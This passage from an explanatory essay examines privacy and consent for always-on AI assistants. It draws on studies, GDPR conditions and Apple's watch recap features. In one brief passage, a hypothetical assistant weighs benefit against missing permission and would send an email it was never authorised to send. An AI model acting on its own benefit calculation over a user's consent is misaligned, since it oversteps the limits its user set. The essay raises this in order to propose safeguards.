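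The percentages overstate the risk of a single message, because Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any one of five replies revealed the fact. Some of the guesses were also easy. For example, a reply that mentioned carrying insulin counted as an indirect leak because it did not contain the word "diabetes".

### What a person thinks is right

The moral AI would hold its user's values in numbers, a record of their decisions, and perhaps patterns in their judgement that they had never noticed. O'Neill and colleagues consider such data especially sensitive because morality is central to people's sense of who they are, and because people tolerate moral disagreement less well than other kinds. Until now, others could learn about someone's values only in pieces, from what the person said and did or from rumour.

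Many people would want to see everything that constant monitoring reveals about a person. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wonders whether a prospective tenant respects property, someone who suspects that their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is not so bad, and a parent choosing a babysitter. Employers, lenders, divorce lawyers, police and security services would also be interested, and some of them might claim a legitimate reason to look. A thief could use the data for blackmail, and a government could use them to find dissidents.

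They might also be misled. If the moral AI had lowered a habitual speeder's weight on legality to match their driving, the landlord would conclude that the speeder believed the law mattered little, when they only had a bad habit.

People who never use such a system could lose privacy too. If its records showed that users of a certain age, occupation and taste in music tended to hold a certain view, anyone could guess that a non-user with the same traits held it too. O'Neill and colleagues fear discrimination against groups that have long suffered it, and against groups that nobody had recognised until the data revealed a pattern. They conclude that we have reason to be wary of highly personalised moral assistants until law, technology and social norms have developed much further.

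A purpose-built moral adviser could learn a person's values by watching what the person chooses. An assistant with access to an inbox can also observe choices, such as which charities its owner supports, whom they have stopped answering and what they tell the tax office. This could give a company the material for a moral profile without anyone having to specify how much weight they give each value.

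### Does it matter if nobody looks?

Those who collect data on this scale can reply that hardly anyone ever looks at the data. *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) examines a famous version of this reply. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were gathering internet and phone records in bulk for their analysts to search. Critics called this a vast invasion of privacy, while the agencies saw no invasion if no analyst had opened the records. Macnish thinks the critics were assuming the control account of privacy and the agencies were assuming the access account.

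Macnish sides with the access account and argues for it with the example of a diary. Its owner leaves it in a café, comes back half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. The owner has lost control of the diary, but he has lost no privacy if the stranger didn't open it. Macnish then changes the example. The stranger has not read the diary, but she sees that the owner is alarmed, pretends that she has read it, and demands £100,000 for her silence. The owner has still lost no privacy, but he is worse off than if she had read every page and kept quiet.

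Unread data can therefore do harm, which Macnish explains by separating the person who gains from the person who suffers the consequences. While the owner has the diary, he decides what happens to its contents and bears the consequences himself. Once the stranger has it, she can profit from selling the contents while his reputation suffers. A company that stores Tom's summaries is in the stranger's position with respect to Anna, although law, conscience or concern for its reputation may restrain it.

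Philosophers who favour the control account object that this describes real invasions as mere threats. Julie Inness, whose arguments Macnish discusses, gives the example of a woman who hides under her bed from a man looking in at her window. He sees nothing of her, but she would surely say he was invading her privacy. Macnish answers that the man does invade a private space, but only threatens to learn something about her. His answer is consistent, but it gives the woman, or a person whose messages sit unread on a server, little reason to care whether the word is "invasion" or "threat".

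Elliott and Soifer also deny that unread data diminish what they call privacy "per se". They argue that privacy matters because people care how others see them and choose what to reveal accordingly. An algorithm that refuses someone a mortgage may seriously damage their "security interests", meaning their interest in not being harmed through the use of their information, but it does not see them in any particular light. Elliott and Soifer compare it to a neighbour's cat, which, unlike its owner, attaches no meaning to what it sees. Kerr, in *Schrödinger's Robot*, finds a similar attitude in law, where robots and AIs count as nothing when privacy is at issue.

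The comparison with a cat suits a credit-scoring program better than a personal assistant. Elliott and Soifer point out that mass surveillance data are often anonymous by the time a person sees them, but an assistant's records belong to a named account. They also say that people rarely find out how an automated system has profiled them, so the profile can't affect how they see themselves. But an assistant reveals its profile of the user whenever it gives advice. Unlike a cat, it can also write a summary of the dinner.

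Register and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could have strong access. If strong access requires only an understanding of what information means, they think AI agents may have it relatively soon. If it requires conscious experience, they think this is less likely but do not rule it out. An assistant with strong access would diminish its user's privacy even if no human ever saw the data, and someone who kept it on all day would hardly ever be alone. An assistant without strong access could be good for privacy, because a person could get help with a drinking problem or a failing marriage without another person knowing.

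The outcome of this dispute matters less to Anna than it might seem. If Macnish is right, she has not yet lost any privacy through the unread copy of her diagnosis, but the copy has exposed her to a risk that she did not choose and that brings her no benefit.

### Watching what one says

People may also change their behaviour because somebody could be watching. Macnish compares this to Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates can't see whether the guard in the central tower is watching them and so behave as if he always is. He expects people who fear the state's files on them to stay away from lawful demonstrations and keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Rouvroy (2008), in *Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence*, calls such behaviour "anticipative conformity" and considers it a threat to people's freedom to develop their own personality.

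Prisoners and dissidents have a strong reason to be careful because they fear punishment. Tom chose his assistant, can switch it off and does not expect it to report him. Mooradian (2024), in *Conversational Agents and Personal Privacy Harms Case Study*, asks whether any of the effect would remain in such a case. His fictional adviser, iSoph, watches its user through cameras and follows everything they do on their computer, but it can't send data to anyone, including its maker, and the user is certain of this. One afternoon it remarks on exactly how long they have spent on social media and recommends articles to balance their political views. Mooradian argues that after enough such remarks the user may feel watched and judged, and may start to avoid things they would otherwise do. They know that iSoph is a machine, but its fluent speech sets off the same half-conscious reactions as a person's.

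Mooradian's case is a thought experiment, and research on how people behave with talking machines has found that they sometimes disclose more and sometimes less. Register and colleagues cite studies in which people grew more trusting and more willing to share as they got used to an AI system. In one study of Replika, a companion chatbot, users confided more when the chatbot seemed human and authentic. Other studies found that discomfort with robots and AI agents made people hold back. Some people, overwhelmed by the work of protecting their information, give up and disclose more, a response called "privacy fatigue". Some users of an always-on assistant may therefore say too much to it, while others become guarded.

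The students in the sensor experiments by Häusser and colleagues walked roughly the same amount whether or not they knew a device was counting their steps. But few people are embarrassed by their steps, so the result is little evidence of whether someone would look up a symptom, complain about their boss or confide in a friend with an assistant listening. Anna might well have kept her diagnosis to herself if she had known about Tom's phone.

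### What the technical remedies protect

Engineers have several ways to reduce these risks, and each deals with a different one.

An assistant can process data on the user's own device. If the recording of Tom's dinner never leaves his phone, the company's employees can't read it, a break-in at the company's servers can't expose it, and a government can't demand it from the company. But anyone who can unlock the phone can still read the summary, including a partner, a thief or an employer who owns the device. Local processing also doesn't limit what the assistant sends to others, so an assistant running entirely on the phone could still send a hotel a message about the insulin.

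Deletion after use limits how long a secret is at risk. It is the most direct protection against inferences from a long record, because nobody can chart fifteen years of someone's memory lapses from data kept for a day. It works only if the system deletes everything that contains the information. Discarding the recording of the dinner does not help Anna if the summary survives, and a stored note may preserve a deleted sentence in different words. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for the memories of AI agents, therefore tests a system before and after a deletion request to check whether it has retained information it should have deleted. Removal is harder still if a company has trained a model on the data. Register and colleagues note that European law gives people a right to have personal data deleted, but that the right does not apply straightforwardly to what a neural network has learned.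 Deletion also cannot take back what an assistant has already told someone. It makes the assistant less useful too, since an assistant that keeps nothing can't remind Tom about the book.

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at either end hold the keys, so a company that carries or stores the data can't read the data. This protects against interception and curious employees. However, a language model normally needs readable text, so the data must be decrypted somewhere. That can happen on the user's device or in an isolated part of a server that the company has designed to keep itself out of, in which case the user has to trust that the company really can't get in. Meta's promise of a version of Muse that "not even Meta" could read depends on solving this problem. Encryption also doesn't limit what recipients see, so it would protect the invitation to Anna's lunch in transit, but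 all six guests would still read about her illness.

An assistant can also collect less. Instead of capturing the whole screen, it can receive short notices of events from particular apps, such as a new calendar entry or a completed food order. It then never receives the bank balance in the next window, or a message that a friend meant only for the user. The notices can still reveal private information. A date and a booking code were enough, with a public directory, to identify the counselling programme, and a calendar entry at the same clinic every Tuesday would also suggest counselling. The assistant also has less information to work with, so it may give worse advice or offer it at the wrong time.

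Although the fictional iSoph processes data locally and encrypts it fully, its user can still feel watched. Mooradian would address this by replacing its conversational voice with something closer to a search engine, which presents information plainly and only in response to a question. That would probably make iSoph less unsettling, but it would also end the unasked advice.

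## Can people consent to monitoring they do not notice?

Always-on advice systems usually rely on their users' consent, because people who have agreed to be monitored have less reason to complain than people who were never asked. Informed consent requires that users understand the monitoring and have a chance to withdraw, and in practice both depend on their being aware of it. But the better unobtrusive monitoring works, the less often anything prompts users to reconsider their consent.

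Nothing reminds Dimitrios, for example, to update the assistant that answers calls in his voice. But forgetting an agreement does not cancel it. People who forget that they joined a gym have still agreed to pay, and the gym does not wrong them by charging the usual fee. However, the fee is the same every month and appears on a bank statement, whereas the information a monitoring system collects changes from day to day and may never be reported to the person being monitored.

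Reactive assistants largely avoid the conflict between asking for consent and staying unobtrusive. Each time someone says a speaker's name, or "wake word", they give a small sign of permission. Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, point out that an assistant without a wake word lacks this sign. If it asked for explicit consent to nearly everything it did, it could no longer offer the seamless help that is its main attraction.

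### One agreement at set-up

Systems usually ask for consent once, when the user sets up a device or installs an app. At that point nobody knows what the data will contain. When Tom turned on the assistant that recorded his dinner with Anna, he could agree to have his conversations recorded, but he could not know that one of them would include a friend's diagnosis. (Anna's consent is a separate problem.) Users also cannot foresee what a system will work out by combining harmless details, such as the appointment date and booking code that together revealed a counselling programme.

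The uses of the data can also change after a person consents. An assistant that starts by sorting email might later estimate its owner's mood from the same messages. Because the owner supplies no new data, there may be no obvious moment to ask for consent again. A company can word its original agreement broadly enough to cover such changes, but users learn almost nothing from an agreement that permits "any data for any helpful purpose". Narrower wording is more informative but goes out of date sooner.

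People also pay little attention to permissions at set-up. In *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores* (Liu and Malkin, 2022), 214 people browsed a realistic app store for a fictional always-listening assistant. They chose from 18 apps, including a calendar, a shopping list and a baby monitor, as if someone had given them the device. Each participant did this twice, each time with a different one of three privacy designs. The table shows the average number of apps they installed under each design.

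| Privacy design | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Every app hears everything | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| An app hears only speech on its own topic | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Speech stays on the device except for details an app needs | 5.7 | 5.2 |

In the first round, the protections made no measurable difference. In the second, people installed significantly fewer apps when there were no protections. Only 29% of participants opened the permissions for even one app in either round, yet 57% cited better privacy as the reason they preferred one of their two designs.

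Before participants entered the store in the first round, Liu and Malkin explained the design and asked questions to check that everyone had understood it, so the participants had not simply missed the protections. They may have concentrated on finding interesting apps until a second design gave them something to compare with the first. Someone setting up a new device has no such comparison, so the first round is probably closer to real life. However, the participants' choices had no consequences, and they might have been more careful with a device that would record their own conversations.

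### Consent in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes. The first two columns of the table follow the account of the law in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023). The third applies each condition to always-on advice systems.

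| Condition | What the GDPR requires | Difficulty for an always-on advice system |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | No clear imbalance of power between the person and the organisation | Employees may not dare to refuse a device their employer provides |
| Specific | The organisation states its purposes and does not use the data in ways incompatible with them | The system looks for ways to help that nobody listed beforehand |
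| Informed | The person knows at least who controls the data and what they are for | Users may mistake another company's app for part of the assistant |
| Unambiguous | The person makes a statement or takes some other clear affirmative action | Continuing to live with a device is neither |
| Withdrawable | The person can withdraw at any time, as easily as they agreed | People do not withdraw from monitoring they have forgotten |
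| Explicit, for sensitive data | The person expressly agrees to stated uses of data on matters such as health, ethnicity or political opinions | The system cannot know whether the next conversation will be about health |

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is a contract, which would probably cover a taxi app that needs to know where to pick up its passenger. Britain's data protection regulator considers it misleading for an organisation to ask for consent if it would use the data anyway. A permission screen can therefore look like a request for consent when the company is relying on a different legal ground. A user who expects to withdraw consent and keep using the service may have to give it up.

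Seymour and colleagues asked eight experts from universities, industry and public bodies to rate 41 possible requirements for consent given by voice. Seven requirements scored highly for relevance, practicality and ease of use. They included a clear statement of agreement, an explanation of how to withdraw, a voice command for withdrawing, and a way to distinguish the request from an app's own speech, such as a different voice. But several experts warned that a spoken dialogue that met every legal requirement would be too long to use. The most likely legal solution was a short dialogue backed by a written privacy policy, but people skip that kind of text at set-up.

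### Asking at the moment of use

If the system asks for each piece of information when it needs it, the user does not have to imagine years of future data when deciding whether to consent. Each request can specify what information is needed and why.

Amazon added spoken requests of this kind to its Alexa assistant in 2021. In Amazon's example, a user orders a taxi through an app, and Alexa asks whether the app may have their name, location and phone number. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) criticises this design, though without testing it on users. By default, Alexa prompts users again if they do not reply within eight seconds. Refusing will probably end the booking they have begun. The exchange takes about twenty seconds and still does not mention who developed the app. At the time, users could give consent by voice but not withdraw it that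 way, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022), in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, tested such requests with an assistant that offered help unasked. They recruited 23 pairs of people who already knew each other, mostly couples and relatives, and had them discuss a dinner, a weekend and a holiday over a video call. A simulated assistant on the screen followed the conversation and displayed information such as weather forecasts and ticket prices. A researcher secretly ran the searches by hand, so the results appeared 5 to 25 seconds late. Before an app could use something a participant had said, a bell rang and a permission request appeared, for example to share the word "Hawaii" with the weather app.

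The requests did help people catch misuse. In each session, an app with no connection to the conversation, such as one for bedtime stories, asked for the last thing said. Participants allowed fewer than a quarter of these requests, and when they did, it was mainly because they were not paying attention or had become used to agreeing. The three sessions lasted only 25 minutes in total, so the safeguard would probably weaken over months of use.

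All participants agreed that an assistant that requested permission every time did so too often. Many preferred a version that Malkin and colleagues described but did not have them try, in which the assistant would approve all requests automatically and let the user review them afterwards. "I still get to control at the end," one said. But few participants had looked at the list of past decisions available during the study, and those who had were mostly just curious. Many said they had forgotten about it. People might check it more after something went wrong, though by then an app could already have the data.

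Participants wanted control over what the assistant did and over their data, but they generally cared more about avoiding interruptions than about deciding exactly what it heard. These wishes are compatible, since people can want to be able to stop the assistant without wanting it to ask them about each step. They are still a problem for consent, because a request that reminds people of the monitoring also interrupts them.

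A short notice that does not wait for an answer might be a compromise. Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, studied notices about apps that ask for personal information through Alexa. They interviewed 21 Alexa users, about half of whom had not realised that other companies made some of the apps and received their information. They then showed 160 people videos of a to-do app that asked for either a phone number to send reminders or a home address it did not need. In most of the videos, a notice of about ten seconds explained that the information would go to the app's developers.

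For the phone number request, people gave their highest rating, 4.03 out of 5, to a notice that came before the request, used Alexa's usual voice, and did not wait for permission. For the unnecessary home address request, they gave their highest rating, 3.93, to a notice that waited, and rated one that did not wait 3.55. This suggests that people accept more interruption when a request seems out of place, although neither difference between waiting and not waiting was statistically clear.

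The experts consulted by Seymour and colleagues favoured a distinct voice for consent, and some of the Alexa users interviewed also suggested one. But when people heard the most popular notice in a different voice, its score fell from 4.03 to 2.62. The experts may still be right about what informs people best, because Sabir and colleagues measured which notices people liked, not which helped them understand where their information was going.

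Participants were also divided about how often they wanted a notice. Sixty-three wanted one only the first time they used an app, 60 wanted one whenever an app asked for personal information, and 31 wanted one occasionally. They had watched a handful of videos and had not experienced the notices in daily use. A notice at every request for personal information would also be far more disruptive on an assistant that listens all day than on an app that asks one question.

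### Consent to collection and consent to action

A person can agree to let an assistant read their email without agreeing to let it send any. Consent to collection covers what a system may hear, record, store and analyse, while consent to action covers what it may do, such as buying a ticket or cancelling a dinner.

Asking for consent to an action, such as a purchase, is much easier than asking for consent to continuous data collection. A purchase happens at a particular moment and has a price and a seller that the user can check, while continuous collection has no such moment. The user will also usually notice an unwanted purchase but may not notice an unwanted recording.

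Participants' worries in Malkin and colleagues' study were overwhelmingly about actions the assistant might take, such as spending their money, messaging their friends or filling their calendars. One imagined that it might hear someone ask whether to cancel dinner and cancel it before anyone had decided. Participants generally considered it safe for the assistant to look up information.

The paper contradicts itself on how participants felt about the constant listening. It reports that the listening did not, on the whole, bother them, but later recommends limiting it on the grounds that most were uncomfortable with it. Participants were also willing to let researchers record them, and 65% already used a smart speaker.

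Tabassum and colleagues asked more directly about collection. Each of their 178 American participants heard a real two-minute conversation from a language archive, imagined being one of the speakers, and suggested at least three services that an always-listening assistant could provide. They then decided whether the assistant could use the conversation for each service. They refused for 47% of the services, allowed it to use part of the conversation for 25%, and all of it for 28%.

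These refusals are striking because participants had suggested the services themselves and considered 77% of them useful. Thirty per cent of participants refused every service they had suggested, while 39% allowed them all, so a single default setting would not suit most people. Participants who already owned a smart speaker were more willing to share. However, participants were judging strangers' conversations, and people may judge their own differently.

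Participants in the survey were sometimes more comfortable with the assistant acting for them than with it giving them information. They were comfortable sharing the conversation in 59% of the cases in which the assistant would contact someone for them, but in only a minority of those in which it would recommend a product or place. However, only 17 of the 517 services involved contacting someone, and some of those were for emergencies. After allowing for other factors, Tabassum and colleagues found that people were less comfortable with the assistant making appointments than with it providing general information.

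The assistants on sale in 2026 focus on asking permission before they act. OpenAI's Dots, for example, wait for approval before requesting a refund on a television that has become cheaper. By then the assistant already has a record of what its owner bought and when. The approval step protects the owner from an unwanted refund request, but it does not ask them to decide again whether the assistant should be looking through their purchases.

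### Agreeing in advance

Defenders of unobtrusive monitoring can reply that people can consent in advance to not being asked each time. Surgical patients agree to be unconscious during an operation, and nobody expects the surgeon to wake them for further instructions. Similarly, someone could agree to let an assistant listen silently all day and speak up only in an emergency.

The comparison with surgery works best when monitoring is limited to a specific task. The patient knows which operation the surgeon will perform, and it will be over within hours. A general permission to listen has no natural end, and is more like letting the surgeon keep operating for years and choose new procedures along the way.

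Advance consent to interruptions is easier to defend, but the person may change their mind at exactly the wrong moment. Suppose that on Sunday a user asks the moral AI to warn them before they send an angry email. On Wednesday they are furious with a colleague and tell it to be quiet. The system could follow Sunday's instruction for one more warning, since that costs the user a few seconds and leaves them free to send the email. It would be much harder to justify continuing to monitor their messages after they had told it to stop, because the right to withdraw would then be worth nothing when they wanted to use it. (Users whose memory or judgement is declining raise further difficulties.)

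Advance consent can also cover actions. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that people who want an assistant to check with them before it buys something or contacts a friend may be willing to skip that step in an emergency. For example, a user could calmly decide beforehand to let the assistant call an ambulance if they do not respond after a fall.

#### Standing rules

Standing rules let people decide once instead of being asked repeatedly. Malkin and colleagues tested rules such as always letting the weather app use place names. Participants much preferred these to a request every time, but nearly half were confused by them. Some did not know whether "always allow" applied to the app or only to the words they had just said, and one assumed the permission would expire at the end of the day. If people misunderstand a rule when they approve it, the rule is poor evidence of what they agreed to.

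A system could instead learn when to ask from the user's earlier answers. A slight majority of participants preferred this to rules, and it spared them from choosing among four options each time. But participants usually refused a request because they did not need the suggestion, not because they thought it invaded their privacy. If someone turns down directions to a familiar restaurant, the assistant might learn that they want to keep their location private. If they accept useful suggestions, it could equally learn that they do not mind what it hears.

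Rules about topics have a similar weakness. Tabassum and colleagues propose letting users block subjects they consider sensitive, but note that topics are a crude guide to sensitivity. Conversations about shopping are usually less sensitive than those about health, yet buying a pregnancy test may be more private than having a cold. A system would also have to process enough of the conversation to recognise the topic before it could enforce such a rule.

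#### Periodic renewal

Seymour and colleagues suggest that assistants check with users again in the weeks and months after they first agree. This would remind people of monitoring they had forgotten, and they could decide better than at set-up because they would have seen what the assistant does. The check could show users a few things the system had recorded or inferred, so that they were judging actual data.

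The proposal is untested, and people may come to approve renewals as automatically as they accept terms and conditions. One of the Alexa users Sabir and colleagues interviewed predicted this response to warnings that appear too often.

Asking users to renew their consent does nothing for people who have stopped paying attention if the monitoring continues when they do not answer. If it stops, forgotten monitoring ends by itself, but so does monitoring that people rely on. Someone who overlooked a renewal request in March could fall in April with the fall detector off. Automatic expiry would be safer for general listening than for a fall detector whose purpose the user understands and which records little else.

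#### A ledger of permissions

The permission ledger proposed by Tang and colleagues addresses a different danger, that a system will treat its own guesses as permission. Only verified consent or withdrawal can change the ledger, and the system must remove unauthorised actions before it compares benefits. In an invented example without this rule, a system scores a well-timed email at 6 and subtracts 4 for lacking permission. It would still send the email, because the result is +2. Under the rule, it could not send the email even if the benefit were 600, though it may still be able to ask for permission. A second limit excludes any action with too high a probability of severe harm, so permission to pay bills would not be enough to let the system pay a large invoice that looked fraudulent.

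This would help if people understood the ledger's entries, but the confusion over "always allow" suggests that many would not. Even an accurate ledger can be full of permissions that the user gave years ago and has forgotten. Expiry dates help with this only if the permissions expire reasonably soon.

The model also places stricter limits on what the system does than on what it collects. The system may always stay silent, but it continues to observe while silent. The model treats lost privacy as a harm that benefits can outweigh, up to an overall limit. A user could therefore withdraw permission for every action, and the system would still listen. To prevent this, the ledger would need to require current permission for each data source, including the microphone and the inbox, and the system would have to stop collecting from a source when that permission ended.

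Malkin and colleagues recommend something close to this for listening. An assistant would normally wait for a command, and users would turn on continuous listening for a particular conversation or a short period. During that time, requests for data could go through automatically, with a record users could check afterwards, but consequential actions would still need approval. Users would know the assistant was listening because they had just turned the mode on, and they would face few interruptions. Five participants admitted that they would forget to turn such a mode off, so it should turn itself off. However, the assistant would miss whatever happened at other times, including problems the user had not foreseen.

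## What about people nearby who never agreed?

A user who turns on a listening mode for one conversation has agreed to it, but the other people in the conversation may not have. Anna never agreed to let Tom's assistant summarise their dinner conversation. In September 2026 Apple announced two watch features, Live Rewind and Siri Recap, that could make situations like hers common.

### What the watch captures

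Apple's support page describes the two features as aids to memory. Both are off until the wearer turns them on.

| | Live Rewind | Siri Recap |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The wearer presses the watch's crown twice | The wearer switches it on, or sets a schedule or location |
| What the wearer gets | The words of the last 15 seconds | A short summary of each conversation |
| Where processing happens | Watch and iPhone | Watch, iPhone and Apple's servers |
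| How long the text lasts | About 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless saved | Up to seven days, unless saved |
| Signal to people nearby | A chime, an animation and a microphone symbol | None listed |

For Siri Recap, sound first enters a sealed part of the watch's chip that apps, the operating system and Apple cannot read. The watch encrypts it and passes it to a similar compartment in the wearer's iPhone, which transcribes the speech and cuts the text to less than half its length. The phone then encrypts this text and sends it to servers that Apple says it cannot look into. The servers write the summary and return it. The devices delete the audio after processing.

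The phone makes a transcript in order to produce a Siri Recap summary, so Apple's statement that the feature "doesn't produce a transcript" is true only of what the wearer receives. The wearer can also keep a summary beyond the seven-day limit by exporting it to another app, such as Notes.

Apple released both features to developers on November 3 in a test version of the watch's software, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). They were still in testing on December 7, and Apple had given no firm date for a wider release. They run only on the two newest models and are unavailable to users under 18. Apple is not offering them in China or, at first, in the European Union.

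### Whose privacy the design protects

Most of these protections stop Apple, thieves and other apps from reading what the wearer has collected, but they don't stop the wearer from collecting it. Whittaker (2026), in *Watch what you say*, points out that Apple has not explained how anyone can opt out of its customers' summaries. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told him that the approach does little for anyone but Apple's customers. Klosowski objects to companies treating privacy as a matter of personal responsibility, when it also depends on what people owe each other.

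Apple's support page has a section on the privacy of people nearby, which lists four protections besides the signals for Live Rewind. The features do not attribute words to speakers. Siri Recap prioritizes conversations the wearer is taking part in, and it pauses when the wearer is listening to something through headphones. It also tries to leave out some sensitive details, such as financial data and government identity numbers. Finally, Apple asks wearers to "consider those around you".

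These would not have helped Anna much. A summary can include a name if somebody says it aloud, and even without one, Tom would know who had told him about her multiple sclerosis. Apple's examples of the sensitive information it filters do not include health information.

An early test also found that Siri Recap did not reliably prioritise the wearer's own conversations. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes wearing the watch over a holiday weekend with Siri Recap on all day. In a café, it summarised his chat with a barista without the barista's knowledge. While Cox sat in a corner typing, it also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. At home, it captured his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch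 Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports that his partner said the therapy summary was inaccurate.

Cox's weekend test shows that such captures happen in ordinary places without any ill intent by the wearer. But it was one reporter's test of unfinished software on its broadest setting, so it does not show how often they happen.

### Does the law require everyone's consent?

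In the United States, whether someone can legally record a conversation without everyone's consent depends on the state. Federal law and the laws of 35 states allow a recording if one party to the conversation consents, according to *Accessibility is not an excuse to forgo privacy* (2023), an article about an earlier recording pendant. In those states, Tom could record his dinner with Anna without her consent. California is among the states that require everyone's consent.

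One-party consent applies only if the person who consents is a party to the conversation. Tom is a party to his dinner with Anna, but Cox was not a party to his partner's therapy session or the chat at the counter. If the watch's summaries count as interception, the wearer's consent would not make capturing those two conversations lawful, even under this more permissive rule.

Apple's main defence would presumably be that its features "don't create audio recordings". A post to the Privacy Forum mailing list, *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, argues that this may not be enough, because all-party consent laws usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording, and a device can eavesdrop without storing sound. The federal Wiretap Act also defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and a summary consists of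 such contents. A blog post, *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026), suggests that a transcription may itself be "a type of saving".

The wearer has defences too. California's all-party rule protects only confidential conversations, which excludes any that the parties could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. It might not protect a barista talking across a counter, but it would almost certainly protect a patient in a therapy session. The federal law applies only to intentional interception, so a wearer who wanted notes of their own meetings could say they never meant to record a conversation at the next table.

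No court has decided whether a summary made without stored audio breaks these laws, or whether switching on a device that listens all day counts as intending to capture everything it picks up. It is also unclear how much of the blame Apple would share. For now, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026), the burden of complying falls on the owners. New Hampshire's justice department told Cox that it was reviewing the technology and had contacted Apple (*State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*, 2026).

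#### The household exemption in Europe

The GDPR does not apply to people who process data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone with an address book would need a legal ground for keeping it. The exemption would probably cover Tom if he kept the summary of a private dinner to himself, but it would not cover him if he used the watch to take notes on clients. It also does not cover a company that supplies the means of processing, so the firm behind Tom's assistant could have duties to Anna that Tom does not.

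It is less clear whether the household exemption applies in public places. In the *Ryneš* case (2014), a Czech man whose windows had been broken put up a camera that filmed his doorway, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not apply because the camera also covered public space. A watch worn in a café also monitors strangers continuously, but it moves with its wearer and keeps text instead of video. The court has not ruled on whether these differences matter. If the exemption did not apply, the wearer would need a legal ground for processing the data and might have to tell people about it, which few wearers could manage in a café.

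### What bystanders notice and want

People can object to a device only if they know it is on. Camera glasses usually show a small light when they record, but according to an analysis of a wearables bill for the California Legislature, many bystanders may still not realise the glasses are recording.

Research on laptop cameras gives some reason for this worry. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people noticed the light beside a webcam when it came on. Only 45% did while working on the computer, and 5% while doing a paper task in front of it. Adding symbols on the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%. Bystanders may be less likely than the laptop users to notice the light on a stranger's glasses, which is smaller and further away, though people may also look at a face more often than at the rim of a screen. A bystander who notices the light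 also has to know that it means recording.

Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno took an augmented-reality device into cafés and interviewed 31 people nearby for *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014). Most were indifferent or negative. Some thought the device differed from a phone camera because it was subtler and made recording easier. Whether they minded depended partly on what they were doing, and they were interested in being asked first and in ways to block recording. The sample was small, and such devices were then a novelty, which may have made people warier or more curious. The study also concerned cameras, which are easier to notice than a microphone in a watch.

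### Is a summary any different from remembering?

Apple compares a recap to notes someone might jot down after a conversation. Nobody needs permission to remember what a friend said or to write it in a diary, so on this view the watch adds nothing Anna could complain about.

The comparison works best for a conversation the wearer took part in, especially if the wearer struggles to do unaided what others can. *Apple is listening* (2026), a blog post that otherwise raises concerns about the watch, describes how liberating it could be for someone who has to ask a colleague to repeat things three times, or who loses whole meetings to a poor working memory. It would be odd to let only people with good memories recall a meeting.

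But the comparison fails for the café. Cox could not have written down the customers' conversation afterwards, because he had not consciously heard it. Taking notes also requires effort, and a person who writes up a dinner decides what to include. A tactful friend might leave out a diagnosis, but Siri Recap makes no such decision on Anna's behalf. Memory is often wrong, and people expect that, but a neat paragraph about a therapy session could persuade someone who was not there.

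Critics reply that scale, permanence and searchability turn remembering into a different act. Permanence is the weakest objection to Apple's design, since an unsaved recap disappears within a week, sooner than many memories do. Searchability matters mainly for the summaries a wearer saves or exports. Scale is the most serious objection. In an invented example, if 20 people are within earshot of a conversation and each has a 5% chance of wearing a device that is listening, the chance that at least one device is listening is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). When wearers are that common, people can hardly avoid being captured, whereas a single careless wearer among the public would affect only the unlucky.

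The number of these devices could grow quickly. Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches, though few are recent enough for these features. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays more than tripled between 2023 and 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. Whittaker is more afraid that rivals will copy Apple's idea without its protections, which would make permanence a problem after all.

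A third position is that social norms will adjust, as they did to phones with cameras. They are already changing in both directions. Cox reports that some people in the Bay Area now assume someone is always recording them. In Britain, several venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted Meta's camera glasses, according to Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026). Norms could settle on tolerance or on prohibition, so bystanders may or may not be better off once they adjust.

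Norms also depend on people being able to see and correct a breach. A diner can glare at someone who films the next table. *Apple is listening* gives a hypothetical example of six friends in a pub, one of them wearing the watch. The other five do not know whether it is on, and few people would have the confidence to ask a friend to turn it off. If they say nothing, the wearer may mistake their embarrassment for acceptance. Their silence could also weaken their legal position, because a law based on reasonable expectations of privacy gives people less protection once everyone expects to be recorded.

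### What could protect bystanders

**Signals** tell people that a device is on. Live Rewind's chime suits a feature that runs for a moment, but Cox found that people in conversation sometimes could not hear it. Siri Recap runs for hours, so people who arrived later would not hear a chime at the start, and repeated chimes would soon make the watch too annoying to wear. A steady light would be more practical if people noticed it, but owners can tamper with lights. Cohen reports in *Meta's Ray-Ban Glasses Now Disable Their Camera* that since July 2026 Meta has disabled the camera on its second-generation glasses if the recording light has been damaged. California's SB 1130, the bill that the legislature's analysis examines, would ban disabling such indicators.

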